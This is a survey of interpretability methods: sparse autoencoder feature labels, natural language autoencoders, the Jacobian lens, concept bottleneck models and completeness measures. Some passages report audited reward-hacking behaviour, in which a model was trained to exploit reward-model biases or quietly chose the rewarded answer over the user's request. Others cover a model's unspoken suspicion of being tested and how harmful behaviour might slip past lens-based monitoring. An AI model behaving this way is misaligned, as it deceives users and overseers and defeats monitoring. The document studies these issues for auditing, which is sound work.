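Ronge and colleagues examined public SAEs for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with feature labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. One feature, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as its label suggested. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

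A feature in layer 29 had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". The researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model then continued with words such as "casket" instead of its original "coffin". The model could still write about the object, so the feature seems to have controlled a string of letters rather than a concept.

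In ordinary text, most words that contain "coff" relate to coffee. A labeller that sees a small sample of passages may never see the word "coffin", and its label can still score well because the test passages rarely contain that word either. Examples chosen because they activate the feature most strongly can be even less representative. Ronge and colleagues quote an earlier warning from Anthropic that features may have further meanings hidden in their weaker activations.

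Other labels failed in different ways. A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on a photographer's exposure settings. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself, but active after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens.

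Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand and also found features for grief, lists and hypothetical statements whose labels held up. The study therefore shows that bad labels are easy to find, but not how common they are.

### Features that respond to an absence

Some features depend on a concept that is absent from all the examples that activate them most strongly. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation.

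Suppose a neuron in an image classifier computes

2 × (setter's coat) − 3 × (spaniel's snout)

where each term is 1 if the picture shows that thing and 0 if not. A picture of an Irish setter gives 2. Adding a spaniel's snout to it gives −1. The pictures with the highest values all show setters without a spaniel in sight, so a labeller would write "Irish setter" and have no way to learn about the snouts.

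To find out whether trained networks do this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each unit in a classifier's last main layer and pasted a small image patch into a corner of each picture. In the network VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen because they activated the unit least lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, random patches lowered it from 0.18 to 0.16, and the chosen patches lowered it to 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer. Units that responded to one breed of dog were often suppressed by features of a similar breed, which would help a network tell the two apart.

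An attempt to correct a network can also fall short if it overlooks what the network infers from a missing feature. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, came with a colourful patch. A standard correction discourages the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. But the corrected network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Discouraging the network from using the patch's absence as well raised the figure to 43%.

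The simplest remedy is to look at the inputs with the lowest values as well as the highest. For SAE features, a researcher would have to inspect the scores before the SAE sets negative ones to zero, because afterward a suppressed feature looks the same as an irrelevant one. Hesse and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they suggest studying language models next.

### One label, many features

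A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 sparse autoencoder features from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. An expert had labelled the features by hand, using only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" occurred 101 times, and 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other.

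McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The label "plural nouns" narrows the choice to 101 features, and choosing among those takes log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, so the label supplies only 2.8 of the 9.5 bits. The average label supplies more, about 6.65 bits, and leaves 2.85, equivalent to choosing among seven features.

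The expert's notes include details that the shared label "plural nouns" left out. Some of the features were active in algebra or scientific writing, one worked in several languages, and others made words such as "are" and "were" more likely.

The usual score cannot detect this problem. It depends only on the label and on when the feature is active, so two features that share a label and are active on the same passages get the same score. All 101 features could have excellent scores. McCann proposes a test that compares each feature with its closest neighbours. A language model receives one passage that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and has to use the label to pick the passage that activates the feature. If "plural nouns" is true of both features, the model will be right about half the time.

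How much this matters depends on how people use the label. SAE features in different layers are separate by construction, and several may deserve the same description. Readers can still tell them apart by their numbers. But reporting that a model "uses the plural-noun feature" is misleading, because it implies there is only one. This collection also covers a narrow area of grammar in which labels are bound to repeat, so the 82% is not an estimate for a whole dictionary.

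McCann expects automated labels to collide even more often, but did not test this. Ronge and colleagues' results suggest that more varied wording would not be enough. They found over 150 features with "coffee" in their labels, and only three of the labels were identical. Five of the features were in the same layer, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each of the five, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists.

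### Checking labels against people's judgements

Researchers can start from labels people have already given to the data instead of writing labels for features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used pictures annotated with attributes such as a bird's striped belly and looked for SAE features that matched those attributes.

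Often no single feature matches an annotation well, because one feature may respond to stripes and another to bellies. One method therefore builds a group of features. It picks the feature that best matches the annotation, sets aside the pictures that feature covers, and repeats this for the remaining pictures until adding another feature no longer helps. The group counts as active if any of its members is active. These groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did.

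Klotz and colleagues then tested the matches on pairs of artificial pictures that differed in one attribute, for instance a bird whose belly changed from solid to striped. A group that represents striped bellies should switch on when the stripes appear. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to such changes, possibly because they contain more features that merely accompany a concept in ordinary pictures. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their method can test only concepts that someone has annotated, so it leaves all other features without a description.

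Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from Been Kim's, asked in *DECODE* why labels fail. Three interpretability researchers each diagnosed an SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They judged 138 to 168 cases by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this estimate, 45 to 51% of the features had labels that fitted, and 43 to 46% were active on passages with no coherent pattern. Only 5 to 9% had a pattern that people could see but the labelling model had missed.

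If these figures are right, better instructions for the labelling model would fix few of the failures, because most come from the SAE. A rule that relied on automatic scores classed 58% of the incoherent features in a test set as well explained. In a few cases, each label was accurate but the division between two features was arbitrary. For example, one feature covered words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another covered "state".

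The percentages are rough, because the classifier's extended judgements agreed much less well with a later, more careful set of diagnoses than the researchers' own judgements did. "No coherent pattern" also means no pattern that these people could find, so a feature that tracks a distinction they had no concept for would end up in the same category as noise.

### From features to paragraphs

A list of labels doesn't tell a reader how the features fit together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, bypass features and turn a whole activation into a few short paragraphs. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

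- The *verbalizer* receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a token, and writes a text.
- The *reconstructor* receives only this text and produces an activation. It uses just the layers up to the one where the original activation came from.

Training makes the second activation resemble the first. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the text and R(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

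‖h − R(z)‖²

Nobody has to know in advance what the activation represents, because the activation itself serves as the answer key.

The researchers report success as variance explained. They divide this average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If the reconstruction has an error of 0.15 and guessing the average has an error of 0.5, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

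Training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this stage, variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes texts for many activations and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns from the same texts. This raised variance explained to 0.6 to 0.8.

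The texts have led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. According to the verbalizer's texts, the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then looked for and found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

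The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by editing the verbalizer's text. In one experiment, the instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward and not just which words it favoured. But the setting was fragile, and the original behaviour was hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

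Whole sentences were more useful than labelled features in an audit of a model with a hidden flaw. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. SAE features pointed to individual biases. The verbalizer's texts gave the common cause of the behaviour, which was exploiting *known reward-model biases*. AI agents using the verbalizer could find this cause without access to the training data.

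### Invented details

The verbalizer's texts contain many false statements. One text, for example, includes the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation. They found that false claims were usually related to the true subject, and that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims repeated across the texts for several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore looked for repeated themes in the texts.

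On average, deleting a true claim from a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. More training should then discourage false claims, but their rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's models. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the rate increased. Chen used other models (Qwen, Gemma and Apertus) and a different way of checking claims, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

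Chen traces part of the problem to the reward. Because the reconstructor makes a single guess, quite different explanations can receive the same reward. Suppose an activation is a single number. Given one text, the activation is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Given another, it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each. For both texts, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they receive the same reward even though they describe different situations. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a text according to the whole range of activations it is compatible with. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

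### What good reconstruction leaves open

Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that the text is a true description. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "king" and "cheese" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but people would misread the texts. The same is true of any reversible code, because the reconstruction error depends only on the original and reconstructed activations.

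The first stage of training keeps the texts close to ordinary English, as does a penalty for drifting too far during the second stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against an arbitrary code like the one with cheese and kings, because the reconstructor must be relying on something that translation preserves.

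A subtler mismatch could pass this test. The false claim about the Korean chronicle may still help the reconstructor because it points to Korean history, and a French translation would point there equally well, but a reader takes the claim as a statement of fact. The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. The paper compares such descriptions with people's reports about their own minds, which can sound sensible without reflecting the process that produced the behaviour.

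The verbalizer is also a capable language model, and it may add things that the activation doesn't contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the output of such models often reflects their own knowledge rather than that of the model under study, and that existing tests of them can be solved from the conversation alone. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained knowledge about the supposed biases. The result is just as useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the activation contained the idea. The same paper compared the verbalizer with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The two models' descriptions of the same activation had only a minority of concepts in common.

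A verbalizer might also merely restate the text the model is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The verbalizers weren't trained on these modified models, but their texts named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied the word from answers that avoid it, though they might have inferred it from the hints.

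Auditors are most interested in statements about what a model suspects or intends, which nobody can check directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried an indirect check. In 7 of 16 evaluations, the texts suggested in more than 5% of cases that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, although the model never mentioned it. If these texts track a real suspicion, they should mention tests less often when a prompt looks more realistic, and they generally did. They also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. This supports using the texts to compare situations, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is true or how strongly the model suspected a test.

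### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that needs less computation. The lens finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. It doesn't need a second language model to interpret the activation. (The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once.)

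An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, the step that turns an activation into a score for every token. This assumes that middle layers and the last layer represent things in the same way. To correct for differences between them, the Jacobian lens first converts the activation with a table of numbers, *J*:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

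Each entry of *J* states how much a small change in one entry of the middle-layer activation *h* changes one entry of the final activation, at the same token or a later one. The researchers average over many positions in 1,000 passages. Effects that depend on a particular context tend to cancel out, while general tendencies remain. The lens is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where *norm* rescales the activation, *W* holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

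Suppose an activation *h* is (1, 2) and the later layers, on average, swap its two entries. Then *J h* is (2, 1). If the token vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "table", and we leave out the rescaling, "spider" scores 2 and "table" scores 1. The logit lens omits the swap, so it would rank "table" first. Multiplying the vector for "spider" by *J* gives (0, 1), the direction in the middle layer that favours "spider", which the researchers call a lens vector.

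In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest-ranked words often named things the model was using but had not mentioned. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange". They also asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the model's readings along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6.

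### A small share of the variance

The researchers use "J-space" for everything that a combination of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can represent. The J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance. They also looked at vectors for single concepts. For soccer, they saved the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 lens vectors captured a median of 6 to 7% of such a vector.

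The researchers then tested what each part does. They had the model think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to replace its choice with another, for instance soccer with rugby, by swapping either the J-space parts of the two concept vectors or the remainders. They scaled all changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for pure lens vectors. Swapping the remainders stopped working when the researchers prevented it from changing the lens readings in later layers.

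A part of an activation that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect on the output, because variance measures how much that part fluctuates, while its effect depends on how later layers use it. Suppose one entry of an activation is always 3 or −3 and another is always 1 or −1, each half the time. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the second entry accounts for 10% of the total. If the next layer outputs "soccer" when the second entry is positive and "rugby" when it is negative, that entry completely determines the answer.

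The gap between 59% and 5% results partly from the method, because the lens picks out directions that affect the model's output. Tasks with an unstated intermediate step, like the one with the spider, are a stronger test. When the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across many layers, accuracy on such tasks fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

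The lens separates what the model is ready to output from everything else, but people have words for much of that other 90% or more. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The information that kept it writing Spanish must have been stored outside the J-space, and "Spanish" is a good name for that information. The model could also continue a passage with an adjective without the word "adjective" appearing in the lens, although the word did appear when the model was asked what part of speech came next.

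Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reconstructions support the same conclusion, recovering 60 to 80% of the variance from a few paragraphs of text. The comparison is loose because most of the models and layers were different. The reconstructor has also learned what activations usually look like, so it can fill in details that the text doesn't describe. The two figures suggest a range but don't settle how much of an activation people could put into words.

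### Limits of the lens

The lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two words that a reader has to put together. Some abstract concepts may be spread over so many words that no one would recognise them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer phrases, but only those from a list of candidates.

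The output is also a list without grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present, but the lens doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something they failed to recognise. Almost nothing is readable in roughly the first third of the layers.

*J-Space* (2026), an outside assessment, points out that interventions with the lens often fail. The researchers tried to replace one concept with another in several kinds of question, such as France with China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 attempts gave the right answer for the new concept. Doubling the strength of the intervention raised this to 101. The original researchers suspect that many attempts fail because the model's representation of a concept doesn't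 match the vector for any single token.

They also warn against relying on the lens alone to monitor a model for dangerous plans. Routine processing can bypass the J-space, as it did when the model kept writing in Spanish. A harmful behaviour might bypass it too if training had reinforced that behaviour often enough.

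## Behaviour that the named concepts do not explain

A set of concepts can account for most of a network's activations without accounting for most of its behaviour. Coverage of activations is the share of their variation that the concepts recover, which was 60 to 80% for Anthropic's written explanations, while coverage of behaviour is the share of the network's outputs that follow from the concepts. The J-space holds at most 10% of an activation's variance but can strongly affect what a model says, so a description of the rest could miss much of what drives the model's behaviour.

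### Predicting from chosen concepts alone

The cleanest way to measure how much behaviour the named concepts explain is to build a network that can use only those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first part scores the input on each concept in a list that people chose. The second part predicts the answer from these scores alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that score, and the prediction changes accordingly.

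The researchers trained such models in several ways. In *independent* training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In *joint* training, both parts learn together, so the concept scores can shift to suit the final task.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh et al., 2020) compared standard image networks with bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a label. On photos of 200 bird species, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified 24.0% when its two stages were trained independently and 19.9% when they were trained jointly. On knee x-rays, ten concepts were enough for the bottleneck models to match or slightly beat the standard network.

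Human concepts can therefore account for nearly all of a behaviour, but both tasks were well suited to them. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade the network had to predict. For the birds, the researchers used majority vote to give every member of a species the same attributes, so the attributes indicated the species more reliably than if each photo had been labelled separately.

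Named concepts explain much less of a model's behaviour when there are too few of them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) used only 22 of the bird attributes. An independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra units that had no assigned meaning, identified 73.3%. The extra units evidently supplied information that the 22 concepts lacked.

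### Concept scores that carry other information

A bottleneck model can also compensate for a missing concept without any extra units. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a task about three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The network had to predict whether at least two were positive, but its concepts covered only the signs of the first two.

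If the signs of the first two numbers agree, they settle the answer. If they differ, the answer depends on the third number, so a model given only these signs has to guess. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network that received the true signs of the first two numbers scored 0.875, the best possible score with that information. But a jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, because its two concept scores also contained information about the third number.

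This is called leakage. A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so 0.81 and 0.93 can both mean "positive" while their difference tells the second part something else. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where *y* is the answer, *c* the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the task with three numbers, the two signs differ half the time, and each such case leaves one bit of uncertainty. H(*y* | *c*) is therefore 0.5. If the scores reveal the answer in every case, the second term is zero and the leakage is half a bit per example.

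Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage also occurs without it. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the first part of another model to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither digit. They then fixed this part and trained the second part to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true labels were "no" for every image, so a model using them could not exceed 50% accuracy, but this model reached 69%. Its scores reflected how far each image was from the boundary between "four" and "not four", which varies with the digit's shape.

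Rounding the scores to yes or no removes much of this information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about chance on tasks whose concepts were irrelevant by design. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a moderate number of rounded concepts captured a surprising amount about the images, even when the concepts were meaningless, random divisions of the input space. Arbitrary yes-or-no questions can narrow down a person's identity in much the same way.

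*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower a model's accuracy. One test is to replace the model's concept scores with the true values. This should help a model that relies on the concepts, since it corrects any mistakes in the scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the replacement helped three kinds of bottleneck model but sharply lowered the accuracy of a fourth, a "label-free" design whose second part had learned to use extra information in the scores.

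Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having, because lists of concepts are almost never complete in practice. The bird model with 500 extra units still recognised the 22 named concepts about as well as the model without the extra units. Correcting its concepts also improved its answers, because training had penalised it for wrong answers when all 22 concepts had their true values. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points. Without that penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

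This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts much as the leak-free one does, in which case the concepts are a correct but partial explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model trained on the same short list explains no more and makes far more mistakes. That is a strong argument for using the leaky model, but anyone who predicts its answers from the 22 concepts will still miss whatever the other units contribute.

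### A score for completeness

Most networks have no bottleneck, so researchers need a way to measure how much of an existing network's behaviour a set of concepts covers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed doing this at one layer. They reduce each activation to its scores along the concept directions, and train a small network to turn these scores back into a full activation. The original network's later layers then process the result. The completeness score is

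η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_network − A_guess)

where A_network is the original network's accuracy, A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores, and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

Suppose a network does the task with three numbers perfectly, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. If we know only the sign of the first number, the best strategy is to answer "yes" whenever it is positive, which is right three quarters of the time. The score is then (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Adding the second sign leaves the best accuracy at 0.75, because we can only guess when the two signs differ. Adding the third raises the score to 1. The second concept seems to contribute nothing, although all three play the same role in the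 task.

Yeh and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the answer is "yes" if an odd number of concepts are present. A set containing all but one of the concepts scores 0, and adding the last one raises the score to 1. A low score therefore doesn't mean most of the concepts are missing.

In a test on IMDB film reviews, an automatic search found four directions with a completeness score of 0.97. The original classifier was 90% accurate, so the four directions preserved an accuracy of about 89%. The researchers then read the phrases closest to each direction. Two directions were mostly negative, with words such as "awful" or "doesn't", and two were mostly positive. Adding phrases typical of the first direction to the test reviews lowered the average score for a positive review from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases typical of the fourth raised it from 0.516 to 0.678.

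This is nearly full coverage, but only of a single distinction that people already use. The score also counts only correct answers, so a set of concepts can be complete in this sense without explaining any of the network's mistakes. Yeh and colleagues add that a complete set of directions could still make no sense to people. In that case, the network might be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

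### When known concepts stop fitting together

A low completeness score shows that something is missing, but not what. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for a more specific sign of a missing concept: the disturbance it can cause in the relationship between two known ones.

Their simplest case is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, one falls as the other rises. At the equator, the traveller is about 10,000 km from each pole. After going 1,000 km north, the traveller is 9,000 km from the North Pole and 11,000 km from the South Pole. If the traveller instead descended from the equator halfway to the Earth's centre, each pole would be only 5,000 km away, measured along a sphere at that depth. Both distances would have shrunk, which the traveller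 could not make sense of without the concept of depth.

To find such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions of two known concepts with those of unnamed SAE features. They give more weight to directions that strongly affect the output of a classifier trained on the same task. Two known concepts and a feature are *frustrated* if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Here *Z* is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ are their similarities to the feature. If S₁ is −0.5 and S₂ is −0.4, their product is +0.2, which suggests that the two concepts should be similar to each other. If *Z* is actually negative, the frustration is 0.2. For each pair of concepts, the researchers use the feature with the largest frustration.

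In simulations, average frustration was 0.198 for travellers on a round Earth and 0.126 for travellers on a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the distances. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ordinary, unweighted similarity between directions did not distinguish the two.

In a larger set of simulations, the researchers controlled how the missing concepts related to the known ones. Bottleneck models were 69.9% accurate when the missing concepts conflicted with the known ones, 71.8% when they agreed, and 78.3% when the two groups were unrelated. Networks without a bottleneck reached about 94% in all three cases, so most of the loss came from the incomplete list of concepts. Conflict lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points more than agreement did.

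Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. One was detecting sarcastic headlines from how positive and how negative they were, with the intensity of the feeling as the missing concept. The other was telling gulls from terns, with the wing pattern missing. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two in both tasks, though the reduction was barely significant (p = 0.049). Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for sarcasm and from 64% to 76% for the birds, but neither increase was statistically significant.

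The method could be useful because it points to a specific pair of concepts and a feature to investigate. But the researchers chose missing concepts they already knew would produce the pattern, so they have not yet shown that the method can find an unknown one. Even the flat Earth had some frustration, and there is no clear threshold above which a concept must be missing. The pattern can also occur without a real contradiction. For example, the hours people spend on sleep, work and leisure all tend to fall as the others rise, because a day has 24 hours.

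### What language models lose

Language models produce far more varied behaviour than a bird classifier, so researchers usually measure coverage by how well the model still predicts text. They replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions, let the later layers run as usual, and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the common formula for the share of the loss recovered:

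recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the unchanged model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss when every entry of the activation is set to zero. A result of 1 means the reconstructions do not increase the loss, and a negative result means the loss is higher with the reconstructions than with zeros.

The recovered share can be high even when the reconstructions do considerable damage, because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.4 with the reconstructions and 10.0 with the layer set to zero. The recovered share is 7.6/8, or 95%, yet the increase of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about a third less probability. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a more informative comparison. Using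 reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Variance explained can be even more misleading. In many language models, a few entries of the activation are extremely large at certain tokens, largely regardless of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction could therefore account for up to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores highly however poorly it reconstructs the rest. If one direction holds 99% of the variance and the SAE recovers all of it but only 80% of the remainder, the total is still 99.8%. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

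The same direction also distorts attempts to find the features that matter most for behaviour. Delisle and Tan removed features one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's predictions worsened. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each SAE had built the main direction from its own set of overlapping features, whose other effects cancelled out. Removing one feature upset this balance and worsened the predictions, so the feature looked important even though it was an accident of training.

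Delisle and Tan addressed this by removing the main direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstructions. The important features then mostly reappeared from run to run, and the reconstructions did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions.

### Dark matter

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error *x* − x̂, the part of an activation *x* that is missing from the SAE's reconstruction x̂. If this error were random noise, nobody could predict it from *x*.

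Much of the error that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make when reconstructing a model's activations turned out to be predictable. Across hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear map from the activations to the errors explained between 15 and 72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the size of the error better, usually explaining 70 to 95% of its variation. Large SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

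Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the map predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. A simple flaw in the method could produce linear error. For instance, if an SAE made every reconstruction 10% too small, the error would always be 0.1*x*. The SAEs did shrink their reconstructions by about this much, but the predicted errors pointed in clearly different directions from the activations, so shrinkage could not fully explain the linear error.

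As SAEs grew, linear error in the middle layers shrank, which suggests that it included features the smaller SAEs had not yet learned. Nonlinear error stayed roughly constant if the number of active features also stayed constant. To see what each kind of error contained, the researchers trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and automatic explanations fitted its features slightly less well. A more powerful way of choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

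Adding either kind of error back to the reconstructions improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error restored, so the remainder is unlikely to be only noise that the model ignores. Nonlinear error may come from structures that a sum of a few directions cannot capture, such as the circles and onions described earlier, or from the SAE itself. Engels and colleagues could predict half of the nonlinear error from the reconstruction x̂, but warned that this is partly because the error is defined in terms of x̂.

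### Tracing single outputs

Attribution graphs are meant to show how features combine to produce a particular output. Researchers replace some of a model's components with a substitute made of features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then remove weak connections and label what is left. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an "error node", which has an effect but no interpretation.

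In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, their findings captured only a small part of the model's mechanism.

The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so this one-quarter figure doesn't measure the share of the model's behaviour that the graphs explain. The failures in the other three quarters don't show how often the model uses unfamiliar concepts, because a graph can also fail when its error nodes are too large or when it has too many familiar parts for anyone to follow. The graphs take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so they fail when that is what needs explaining.

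### From a gap to an unfamiliar concept

The experiments above suggest several reasons why human concepts leave some behaviour unexplained, all more ordinary than the network having concepts that people lack.

One cause of unexplained behaviour is error in the method. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan removed about a third of the error outside the main direction by changing the training procedure but not the model. The same change removed less than 5% in the other models they tested, so there is usually much left to explain.

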